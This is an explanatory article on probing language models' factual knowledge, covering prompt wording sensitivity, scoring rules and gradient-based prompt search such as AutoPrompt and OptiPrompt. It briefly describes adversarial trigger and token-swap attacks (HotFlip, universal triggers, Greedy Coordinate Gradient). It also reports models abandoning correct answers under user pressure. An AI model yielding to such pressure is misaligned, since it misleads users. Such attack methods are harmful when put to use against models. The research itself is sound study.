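# Can a language model's factual knowledge be separated from its sensitivity to wording? The limits of gradient-based prompt search

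## What is being measured when a model is asked for a fact?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to appear in a given place, based on patterns in a very large body of text. Much of that text states facts, so the model can often complete a sentence like "The capital of France is" correctly without looking anything up. Researchers use such completions to estimate how many facts a model holds, but a model may complete one sentence correctly and fail on another that asks for the same fact. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT ranked Intel first for "DirectX is developed by …" but correctly ranked Microsoft first for "… released the DirectX". A test that used only the first sentence would have recorded the fact as missing.

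Gradient-based prompt search is one attempt to keep the result from depending on the sentence a researcher happened to write. A program adjusts the prompt, the text given to the model, step by step to make the correct answer as probable as possible. Judging whether this works requires some idea of how a prompt leads to a score.

### From prompt to answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. BERT, for example, splits the name Jean Marais into "Jean", "Mara" and "is". Each token is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed, about 110 million in the same version, and they contain anything the model has stored about Dante.

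The model combines the prompt's embeddings with its own parameters, layer by layer, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For models that write from left to right, such as the GPT series, these probabilities form the next-token distribution. BERT produces the same kind of distribution for a gap anywhere in a sentence. A gradient lists how much a small change to each adjustable number would raise or lower a chosen quantity, such as the probability of "Florence". Training uses gradients to change the parameters, but prompt search keeps those fixed and changes the prompt instead.

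Researchers in this field usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Dante, place of birth, Florence). To test it, they write a template for the relation, "[X] was born in …", and put Dante in the place of X. The result is a cloze prompt, a sentence with a gap for the model to fill. The model returns its distribution over the gap, and the researcher takes the most probable token:

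predicted object = the token *v* with the highest P(*v* | "Dante was born in …")

If that token is "Florence", the fact scores 1; otherwise, 0. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), notes that the input can also be an ordinary question, such as "Where was Dante born?", which is the more natural form for today's chat models.

The final step discards much of the information. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, also born in Florence, the larger version of BERT gave Rome and Florence about 17 percent each and Naples about 15 percent. Rome ranked first by a margin too small to show in the published figures, so the fact scored 0, the same score it would have received if Florence had ranked last.

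### LAMA and the lower bound

The Conti example comes from LAMA (Language Model Analysis), the benchmark that started this line of work. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. Its most used part takes 41 relations from the public database Wikidata, with one handwritten template and at most 1,000 facts per relation. Every object is a single token, because longer answers would add settings that obscure the measurement. The larger BERT ranked the correct object first for 32.3 percent of these facts, in the top ten for around 60 percent, and in the top hundred for around 80 percent.

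Petroni and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a template. Other templates did better or worse for some relations, so they concluded that their score was a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this to a conventional database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing when a user searches for "is-working-for". By the same reasoning, a badly chosen template can hide facts that the model stores, and a better one can only bring the score closer to the true total.

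This argument accounts only for errors that lower the score, such as those caused by bad wording. The score is a lower bound only if nothing else raises it, which means that every correct answer has to come from a stored fact. The LAMA paper itself warns that BERT may have learned which words tend to occur together without having taken in the sentences that state the facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, later raised a further doubt about prompts that researchers tune on example facts, since such prompts can learn from the examples.

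### What counts as a correct answer

LAMA's rule (take the top token, compare it with the reference) is one of several, and the choice matters more than one might expect.

A researcher can take the model's most probable continuation, called the greedy answer, or draw several answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draws include less probable answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did both with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They put each question to the model after ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 random ones each time. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model gave greedy answers such as "Film director" and "Actor", while the random draws included the correct answer, "Journalist".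 The greedy answer was always correct for 24 percent of facts and sometimes correct for another 23 percent. For a further 17 percent, only the random draws included the right answer. The share of facts counted as known is therefore 24 percent if the greedy answer must always be correct, 47 percent if it must be correct at least once, and 64 percent if a correct random draw is also enough.

When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. Greedy generation takes the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the answer that is most probable overall. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, cite this as one reason not to infer what a model knows from any one generated answer. Sampling more answers has limits too. With three open models from 2023 and 2024, they drew 1,000 answers per question, and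 for 56 percent of the questions none was correct.

Some researchers add a threshold. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, count a fact as answered only when the model gives the correct answer a probability above a cut-off, itself set higher than 0.5. Conti's birthplace would fail that test even if the model had found Florence slightly more probable than Rome. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, instead apply a cut-off of 0.5 to the share of correct answers among eight random draws, excluding draws they could not grade as right or wrong. This version also works for commercial models whose internal probabilities outsiders cannot see.

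The answer then has to be compared with the reference. String matching checks for the same characters, so it rejects "NYC" where the reference is "New York City". Another method is to use a grading model, a second language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer and judges whether the answer is correct. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scoring rules with a grading model on several tests. On a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 prompt templates when it was scored by the probabilities of the answer options. With a grading model, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording is therefore a fault in the scoring. However, the templates varied only the instructions and answer format, not the question itself, so the result is weaker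 evidence about the effect of rewording a fact.

A model that grades answers can usually mark them as not attempted, as well as correct or incorrect. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses these three grades for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. A hedged answer can count as correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) and *Cortex* (2026) use the same three grades. Studies of what a model stores need to treat "not attempted" with care, because a model that answers "I don't know" may still have the fact in its parameters. Claude 3 Haiku left 75.3 percent of the SimpleQA questions unattempted and GPT-4o only 1.0 percent, a gap that reflects how readily each model declines as well as what it stores.

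Graders make mistakes too. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with only two verdicts, which is reassuring for ordinary questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers with false ones to test whether graders would still follow them. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy dropped from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference it had been given, while GPT-5's dropped by only about two points. This problem matters little when the reference is true, but it matters a great deal for controls, in which a researcher repeats a measurement on facts the model cannot have stored, such as deliberately false ones, to see how often the method still reports a find. A grader that rejects answers matching the false target would hide some of these false finds and make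 the method look more reliable than it is.

### Stored, recalled or guessed

If the model correctly fills in "Florence", three different claims are possible. The fact may be stored in the model's parameters. It may be recalled, meaning that it is stored and this wording brought it out. Or the model may have guessed from clues in the prompt, in which case the fact need not be stored. A wrong answer is easier to interpret. It shows that this wording did not bring the fact out, but the fact may still be stored.

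Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, use a quiz to explain the guessing problem. A contestant correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French as a native language, but may have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant says Italian. BERT gave the same two answers. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

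To see how much of BERT's LAMA score came from such clues, they used two filters to build a harder subset, LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"). The first deletes every fact whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as with Apple and Apple Watch. This removed 12 percent of all facts and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. The second gives BERT the prompt "[X] is a common name in the following language: …" for each part of a person's name, and deletes the fact if the correct answer is among the top three predictions. They did the same with cities and countries for relations such as place of birth.

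The smaller BERT scored 29.2 percent on the original questions, 22.3 percent after the first filter and 20.2 percent after both. A version of BERT that received a separately learned vector for each person or thing in place of the name fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent, which suggests that the names caused the larger drop, not that the remaining questions were harder. These scores don't show whether BERT knew any particular fact. It may well store the native language of some people whose names make it obvious, and the filter deletes those facts along with the guesses.

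Besides names, a model can use the frequency of answers as a clue. Over half of LAMA's native-language facts have French as the answer, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that always naming the most common object for each relation would score 22.0 percent overall. On LAMA-UHN, Zhong and colleagues report 23.8 percent for that strategy and 21.8 percent for BERT with the handwritten templates. The comparison slightly disadvantages BERT, which was not given the most common answers. Still, it shows that a raw percentage is weak evidence of how much a model has stored.

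An answer that stays the same when a question is reworded can still be a guess. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) distinguish unstable guesses, which change with the wording, from predictions based on a rule of thumb, such as placing Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. The name sounds Swedish however the question is phrased, so the prediction can remain stable. To collect clean examples of such predictions, the researchers invented people, about whom no model could have stored anything, and kept the predictions that ranked among the top three for at least five paraphrases. They found thousands in GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models, all from 2023 or earlier. They also re-examined 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL completions that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts, and judged 510 of them likely to rest on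 such rules of thumb.

### One wording or every wording

A researcher who tests several wordings of each fact has to decide how many must succeed for the fact to count as known. The existential standard requires at least one, while the universal standard requires every wording tested. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that LAMA's definition requires only one successful wording, and ask whether a model knows Germany's capital if it completes one sentence about it with Berlin and a paraphrase with Hamburg. Yin and colleagues use the existential standard for their knowledge boundary, the supposed line around all the facts that at least one wording can elicit.

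The two standards suit different questions. One genuine success is enough to show that the parameters carry a fact, however many other wordings fail, but the failures count when judging whether people can rely on the model. Calderon and colleagues therefore use both standards. They count a fact as stored ("encoded", in their terms) if the model reproduces it in at least one of two tasks that restore its original context, and as known only if the model correctly answers all four differently phrased questions, two of which reverse the relation.

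Each standard can also produce its own kind of error. The existential standard can overstate what a model knows by counting a fact that the parameters do not carry. Suppose a model lacks a fact but has a 5 percent chance of producing the answer by luck under any one wording. Over 20 independent wordings, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and one is enough to pass. The universal standard, read as a test of storage, can understate what a model knows by missing a fact that the parameters do carry. A model that stores the fact and recalls it 95 percent of the time would answer correctly under all 20 wordings with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so it would usually fail. Real wordings are not independent, as the invented people show, so the true figures will differ, but adding wordings still makes the existential standard easier to pass and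 the universal standard harder. Gradient-based search makes the existential standard easier to pass than any list of paraphrases does, because it selects each change to the prompt for making the expected answer more probable.

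## How much does wording change a model's answers?

Estimates of the effect vary widely. In 2019, changing one word in a prompt shifted BERT's accuracy on one relation by 23 percentage points. In 2026, a test of 13 newer models found no significant effect of phrasing. The results differ partly because newer models are less sensitive to wording. Researchers also changed different things, from a single synonym to the whole conversation before the question, and scored the answers in different ways.

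### Early estimates, 2019 to 2024

Jiang and colleagues, who reported the DirectX example, wanted a better estimate of how many facts BERT holds, so they searched automatically for better prompts. Their first method found Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and kept the words that connect them. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields the prompt "x was born in y". Their second method paraphrased an existing prompt by translating it into German and back. They chose the best prompts for each relation on a separate set of facts, then tested them on LAMA. They called the resulting collection of prompts LPAQA.

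For the smaller BERT, the best single prompt per relation raised accuracy from 31.1 to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6 percent. If a fact counts as correct when at least one prompt produces the right answer, the score was 52.6 percent.

Some of the new prompts differ in meaning as well as wording, so wording doesn't explain all of this. Replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" raised accuracy on that relation by 60 points, but a person can belong to a religion without converting. The one-word changes are better evidence of the effect of wording. Accuracy rose by 23.2 points when "plays in y position" became "plays at y position", and by 10.8 points when "was created in" became "was made in".

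In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested models on ParaRel, a dataset of 328 expert-checked prompts for 38 relations. Annotators accepted 95.5 percent of a sample as true paraphrases. The researchers measured consistency, the share of prompt pairs for which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong. A consistent model would name the same channel for "Homeland premiered on …" and "Homeland originally aired on …". The larger BERT gave matching answers for 61.1 percent of pairs. It could choose only among objects that occur with the relation, so it would probably be less consistent if it could answer with any word.

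Consistency alone is weak evidence that a model stores facts, since a model that always names the most common object for a relation is perfectly consistent. Accuracy across wordings is more informative. The larger BERT answered 29.5 percent of facts correctly under every wording and 65.7 percent under at least one, so for roughly 36 percent of the facts, whether it answered correctly depended on the wording.

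Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, worked on a much larger scale and with later models, including Meta's Llama 3. Their dataset, MyriadLAMA, has 100 templates for each relation. People wrote five of them, and GPT-4 paraphrased those five to produce the other 95. The dataset also varies the name of the subject, for a total of about 260 prompts for each pair of subject and relation. They tested some models both with no worked examples and with four that used the question's template but different facts.

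The table shows the percentage of facts answered correctly on each of the three datasets. The rows use different facts and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

| Dataset and model | One wording | Best wording per relation | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPAQA, smaller BERT | 31.1 (handwritten) | 34.1 | 52.6 | – |
| ParaRel, larger BERT | 48.1 (handwritten) | – | 65.7 | 29.5 |
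| MyriadLAMA, Llama 3 8B, no examples | 34.3 (average) | 71.0 | 87.6 | – |
| MyriadLAMA, Llama 3 8B, four examples | 72.7 (average) | 77.3 | 86.3 | – |

Four examples more than doubled Llama 3's average score without adding any facts to its parameters, partly because this version of the model had not been trained to follow instructions. The examples raised the share of its answers that were one word long, as the prompt required, from 16 to 92 percent. Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording is therefore a failure to identify the kind of answer the user wants. That failure can't explain all of the improvement, because Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model with instruction training, already gave one-word answers 89 percent of the time without examples, and its average accuracy still rose from 43 to 66 percent.

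The figures for "at least one wording" barely differ between the two Llama 3 rows, so they may be close to the number of facts the model stores. However, with about 260 attempts per fact, some answers may be correct by chance, and Zhao and colleagues did not run a control to count these.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

On MyriadLAMA, Llama 3 8B was right 73 percent of the time when given four matching examples, but two prompts for the same fact produced matching answers only 40 percent of the time. One likely reason is that the benchmark accepts several correct answers. Both "UK" and "Britain" are correct for John Lennon's birthplace, but string matching counts them as a disagreement.

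Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that faults like this account for much of the sensitivity that earlier researchers reported. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 templates each, most of them paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the answers twice wherever a conventional scoring rule existed, once with that rule and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader.

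The conventional way to score a multiple-choice test is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. This can misidentify the model's choice when the template requires a particular form of reply. One of the templates requires the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will start with "I", so the probability of a bare letter at that point is a poor guide to its choice.

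Hua and colleagues also report how consistent the models' ranking was across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the order never changes. Each row compares the same models under both methods: the four open models for the three science tests, Llama 3.1 and the three commercial models for NarrativeQA, and all seven for MATH.

| Test | Conventional scoring | Grading model |
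|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The row for MATH also supports the argument. The conventional scorer for that test simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them, so it recognizes a correct answer in any form. A grading model therefore had almost no scoring errors to correct.

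Older models gave the same result. Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, averaged 37 percent with a standard deviation of 14 points under conventional scoring, and 56 percent with a standard deviation of under 2 points when a model graded its answers. The improvement therefore can't come from newer models being less sensitive to wording.

SimpleQA was the only test of short factual questions in the set. Its templates just added a lead-in such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question". It had no conventional scorer, so there is no before-and-after comparison for it.

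Human grading in the same study also showed more variation across templates than the averages did. Annotators graded 50 questions per test under all 12 templates, and the verdict was the same every time for 73 percent of the questions. On GPQA Diamond the figure was only 52 percent, so at least one template changed the result for almost half of the questions. Agreement was higher on SimpleQA, at 88 percent, but a question that the model gets wrong under every template also counts as perfect agreement.

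Researchers who reword the question itself tend to find larger effects. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models were less accurate when the questions in well-known tests were paraphrased, although their ranking stayed largely the same. One explanation is that the original questions were in the models' training data. If so, part of the drop occurred because the paraphrases no longer matched memorized questions, and the models may recall the underlying facts as easily as before.

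Paraphrasing can also change the question. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had two open models write nine variations each of 11,469 questions. One original question was in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the model correctly answered Khartoum. When the question was instead at which "geographical location" they meet, the model replied "Sudan's confluence". The researchers counted this as an error caused by wording, but the new question doesn't call for a city, and the reply is a reasonable (if unhelpful) answer to it.

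### Equal averages can hide changes in individual facts

Calderon and colleagues ran the most direct test of phrasing on recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wrote four pairs of questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In each pair, one question stays close to the source text and the other asks the same thing in more natural language. The pairs cover questions about the object and reverse questions about the subject, each in an open and a multiple-choice version. They tested 13 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and none of the 104 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two phrasings.

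This is good evidence that neither style of question is much easier than the other, but weaker evidence that phrasing has no effect on individual facts. The researchers describe the tests as comparing the distributions of performance, but they first reduced each question to a success or a failure, using their cut-off of 0.5. With only two possible values, each distribution is determined by its share of successes. If that share is the same for both phrasings, the distributions are identical, even if the successes belong to different facts.

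Suppose a researcher asks about ten facts in two wordings, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Wording B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Both wordings score 60 percent, and comparing the two distributions shows no difference. Yet the model's correctness changed on eight of the ten facts. All ten count as known under the existential standard, but only facts 5 and 6 do under the universal standard. If the model had answered the same six facts correctly both times, the averages would be the same, but six facts would count as known under both standards.

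Matching the answers fact by fact does not automatically solve this. McNemar's test, a common choice for paired results of this kind, compares the number of facts that only wording A brings out (*b*) with the number that only wording B brings out (*c*):

test statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* and *c* are both 4, so the statistic is zero. The test can show that one wording is better than the other, but measuring how often wording matters requires *b* + *c*, the number of facts whose result changed. Calderon and colleagues do not report that number.

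The tests could also have missed small differences in the averages. About five of 104 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so the researchers applied a strict correction. Under that correction, a single result would need a *p*-value below about 0.0001 to be significant on its own. With success rates near 60 percent, that threshold corresponds to a gap of about 6 percentage points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. A paired test would detect smaller gaps.

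Other researchers have started to report the missing quantities. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can hide instability, and recommends three figures: accuracy averaged over paraphrases, accuracy when the model must answer every paraphrase correctly, and accuracy when one correct answer is enough. In the ten-fact example these are 60, 20 and 100 percent. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) measures how many initially correct answers become wrong under at least one of five meaning-preserving paraphrases. Larger models made fewer errors on individual paraphrases, but still failed on some questions when judged by their worst paraphrase. The paraphrases came from a generator built to expose such failures, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures.

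Even a count of changed facts needs a control. If a model has close to an even chance of answering a question correctly, its result may flip when a researcher repeats the question in the same words. Only flips beyond the number that repetition produces are evidence that wording matters. Calderon and colleagues take a majority over eight answers, which reduces this noise but does not remove it.

### The conversation before the question

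A prompt also includes everything that came earlier in the conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested what happens when a user insists on a false answer. They started with 1,500 factual questions and kept only those a model answered correctly when worded two different ways. The simulated user then contradicted the model, asserted a specific false answer, repeated it, and finally appealed to authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and continued it in several different ways.

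The eight models run locally were small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Changes in wording altered Llama 3.2 3B's answers to 300 of 313 questions. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the share of answers that changed fell with size, from 90 percent for the smallest to 55 percent for the largest.

In a follow-up on 46 of these cases, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B the same final question after different conversation histories. It answered 16 correctly after the full conversation, and 42 when the researchers replaced that conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so missing facts can't explain the additional errors after the full conversation. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

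How the user applied pressure also mattered. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the user spread the pressure over several messages than when the last message contained all the same content. The researchers wrote 12 alternative messages to replace a standard contradiction. With the same model, these ranged from 22 points less effective than the standard message to 8 points more effective, though on only 36 questions.

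Rewording the final question had much less effect. After Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false answer, it gave the correct one in 24 of 47 cases with the original wording and in 29 with a new one. After five neutral exchanges, the figures were 33 and 37. Neither difference was significant. This fits the result of Calderon and colleagues, but it is less surprising because the experiment used only facts that had already survived one change of wording, which excluded those most sensitive to phrasing.

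The strict grader also rejected some correct answers. One DeepSeek model seemed to fail eight times in fresh conversations, but in three of those cases it had stated the correct answer in a full sentence.

### Which changes still matter, and for which models?

Format changes matter least, provided the model can follow instructions and a competent grader reads its answers. They matter more for base models, which have only learned to continue text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared chat models with their base models on ARC, a school science test, and found that almost all the chat models were less sensitive. Larger models were also less sensitive, and including one worked example in the prompt reduced sensitivity sharply.

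Zhao and colleagues also found examples useful, but their other results differ. Without examples, larger versions of Llama 2 were no steadier than smaller ones, and instruction training made the answers to paraphrased prompts less consistent. The difference may come from the tests, since ARC lists the possible answers while MyriadLAMA requires the model to produce the object itself, which is closer to what is needed to test stored facts.

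Some recent papers still describe language models in general as highly sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat. That model dates from 2023, and the gap between best and worst can only grow as researchers try more prompts. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much an ordinary change of wording affects a current model.

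Synonyms and rephrased questions appear to have a small average effect on recent models' answers. Answers about individual facts can still change, and the studies of the strongest models do not establish how many do. Some indirect evidence suggests that these models are steadier than weaker ones. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave largely consistent answers across prompt wordings, with agreement scores of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two weaker open models scored 0.39 and 0.05. The questions were about medical images, so the scores do not directly measure recall of facts.

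The preceding conversation can have the largest effect, but the clearest case is one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger open models through commercial providers. These models answered correctly in 79 of 87 cases with the misleading conversation still in place and in 75 after a fresh start, so clearing the history did not help in general. They answered correctly in only 57 cases when the researchers reworded the question and put five neutral exchanges before it. The rewording, the added exchanges or both could have caused that drop.

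Gradient-based search requires access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers can run it only on open models, and searching small ones takes the least compute. The answers of many small open models also depend most on the prompt, so a search has many opportunities to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

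## How does a gradient-based search find a prompt?

BERT's vocabulary has about 29,000 tokens, so there are roughly 2 × 10²² possible five-token prompts. No one can test them all, so researchers use gradients to decide which ones to try. A forward pass runs the model on a prompt and computes the answer's probability. A backward pass then works back from that probability to the prompt, computing how a small change to each number in the prompt's embeddings would affect it.

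But tokens can't change by small amounts. A program can add 0.01 to one of the numbers that represent "born", but the result isn't the embedding of any word. Some researchers therefore use the gradient only to suggest which real tokens to try, which produces a hard prompt, made entirely of tokens from the vocabulary. Others let the numbers change freely. This produces a soft prompt, a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that need not match any token.

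### Searching for tokens: AutoPrompt

The search method for hard prompts began with *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which looks for single-character changes that make a classifier mislabel a news article. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label from world news, with 57 percent confidence, to science and technology, with 95 percent. Testing every possible change exactly would take a forward pass for each, so *HotFlip* uses the gradient to estimate all their effects from one forward and one backward pass.

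Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to find short strings meant to change a model's prediction when added to any input. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews cut one model's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, turned this attack into a way to bring out facts. Their template consists of the subject, a fixed number of "trigger" tokens and the gap:

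[X] T₁ T₂ T₃ T₄ T₅ …

X is Dante for one fact and Conti for another, but all facts about place of birth share the same five triggers. The researchers collected up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them from LAMA's test set. They used 80 percent to search for triggers and the rest to compare the resulting prompts.

Every trigger position starts out holding BERT's mask token, the marker for a gap. The program then repeats four steps:

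1. Run the model on a batch of facts, and compute the gradient of the correct objects' log-probability with respect to the embedding at one trigger position.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary with that gradient, and shortlist the *k* tokens with the highest scores.
3. Put each shortlisted token into the prompt in turn, and run the model on a separate batch of facts. This takes *k* forward passes.
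4. Keep the token that makes the correct objects most probable.

After each round, the program tests the prompt on the facts held back for comparison. When the search ends, it returns the prompt that scored best, which may not be the last one.

The score in step 2 comes from a linear (or first-order) estimate, which assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the old token to the new one:

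estimated change in log P = (**e**_new − **e**_current) · **g**

Here **e** is a token's embedding, **g** is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. The term **e**_current · **g** is the same for every candidate, so AutoPrompt drops it and ranks tokens by **e**_new · **g**.

### One replacement worked by hand

Suppose that embeddings had two numbers instead of 768, and that the search used a single fact, (Dante, place of birth, Florence). The current trigger has the embedding (1, 1), "Florence" has a probability of 5 percent, and the gradient of its log-probability is (2, 1). If the embedding's two numbers change by *a* and *b*, the true change in log-probability is 2*a* + *b* − *a*². A real model has no simple formula for this change, so the program has to run the model to find it.

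| Token | Embedding | Score (**e** · **g**) | Estimated change | True change | Probability of "Florence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| current trigger | (1, 1) | 3 | – | – | 5.0% |
| "city" | (2.5, 1) | 6 | +3 | +0.75 | 10.6% |
| "near" | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | +1.5 | +1.25 | 17.5% |
| "plays" | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0.4% |

The estimate correctly ranks "plays" last, but it ranks "city" above "near", which is the better choice. The forward passes correct this mistake with a shortlist of two, but the program would never test "near" with a shortlist of one.

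The estimate is wrong because it leaves out the *a*² term. The first number changes by 0.5 for "near" and by 1.5 for "city", so the distance for "city" is three times as large and the error nine times as large. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation to compare two wordings of a question, and its error is also of the order of the squared distance. This error matters for token swaps because embeddings tend to lie far apart, so even the smallest swap can be a large step.

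Replacing one token at a time can also miss pairs of tokens that help only when they appear together. Shin and colleagues say their search is sometimes brittle for this kind of reason. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used successor from 2023, picks positions at random and tries random samples from the shortlist. *ADAPT* (2026) points out that this method still assumes the gradient predicts the effect of a swap.

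*Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2026) relies on the gradient for less. Its program uses gradients to find the parts of a prompt that most affect the result, then has a language model propose natural replacements for them. (Some other tools claim to use "textual gradients", which are written criticisms of a prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that these tools often improve prompts, but that the comparison with gradients doesn't accurately explain how.)

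### What the found prompts look like

AutoPrompt raised the smaller BERT's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1 percent with the handwritten templates to 43.3 percent. Few of its prompts are sentences. The table lists some of them with BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Relation | Handwritten template | Accuracy | Found prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | The native language of [X] is … | 74.5 | [X]PA communerug speaks proper … | 84.9 |
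| Genre | [X] plays … music | 0.7 | [X] freaking genre orchestra fiction acid … | 60.0 |
| Citizenship | [X] is … citizen | 0.0 | [X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing … | 46.1 |
| Place of death | [X] died in … | 32.1 | [X] reorganizationotype photographic studio in … | 33.5 |
| Capital of | [X] is the capital of … | 81.1 | [X] boasts native territory traditionally called … | 63.3 |

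The largest gains reflect flaws in the handwritten templates as much as the strength of the search. LAMA's reference answers for citizenship are countries, but "[X] is … citizen" calls for an adjective. For Jens Evensen, BERT filled the gap with "Danish", which is the wrong nationality but the right part of speech; the reference answer was "Norway". The ordinary phrase "[X] is a citizen of …", one of the prompts that Jiang and colleagues collected, scored 41.5 percent on this relation, compared with 46.7 percent for AutoPrompt in the same test. Where the handwritten template was already clear, the search raised the score less or lowered it. It did worse than the template on six of the 41 relations, including place of birth.

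A prompt can be unreadable and still work much like an ordinary question. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) replaced many natural prompts with unintelligible ones that lead to similar outputs and also work on other models. But an unreadable prompt can also lead the model to answer without using the subject. For the relation "position held", AutoPrompt produced "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated …", and Zhong and colleagues found that with this prompt BERT answers "bishop" for every subject in LAMA.

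Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and all objects in the training facts from the trigger positions. That rule excludes "bishop" but not "consecrated", which often appears near "bishop".

### Searching for vectors: OptiPrompt

Zhong and colleagues considered the restriction to real tokens artificial, and removed it. Their method, OptiPrompt, keeps AutoPrompt's template but puts freely adjustable vectors in the trigger positions:

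[X] V₁ V₂ V₃ V₄ V₅ …

With five vectors for the smaller BERT, the search adjusts 3,840 numbers while the model's parameters stay fixed. It looks for the values that give the lowest loss over the *N* training facts for a relation:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(object | prompt containing the subject)

The sum runs over all *N* facts. A fact adds about 3.0 to it if the correct object has a probability of 5 percent, about 0.7 at 50 percent, and nothing at 100 percent. The program lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each vector a small step in the direction that reduces it:

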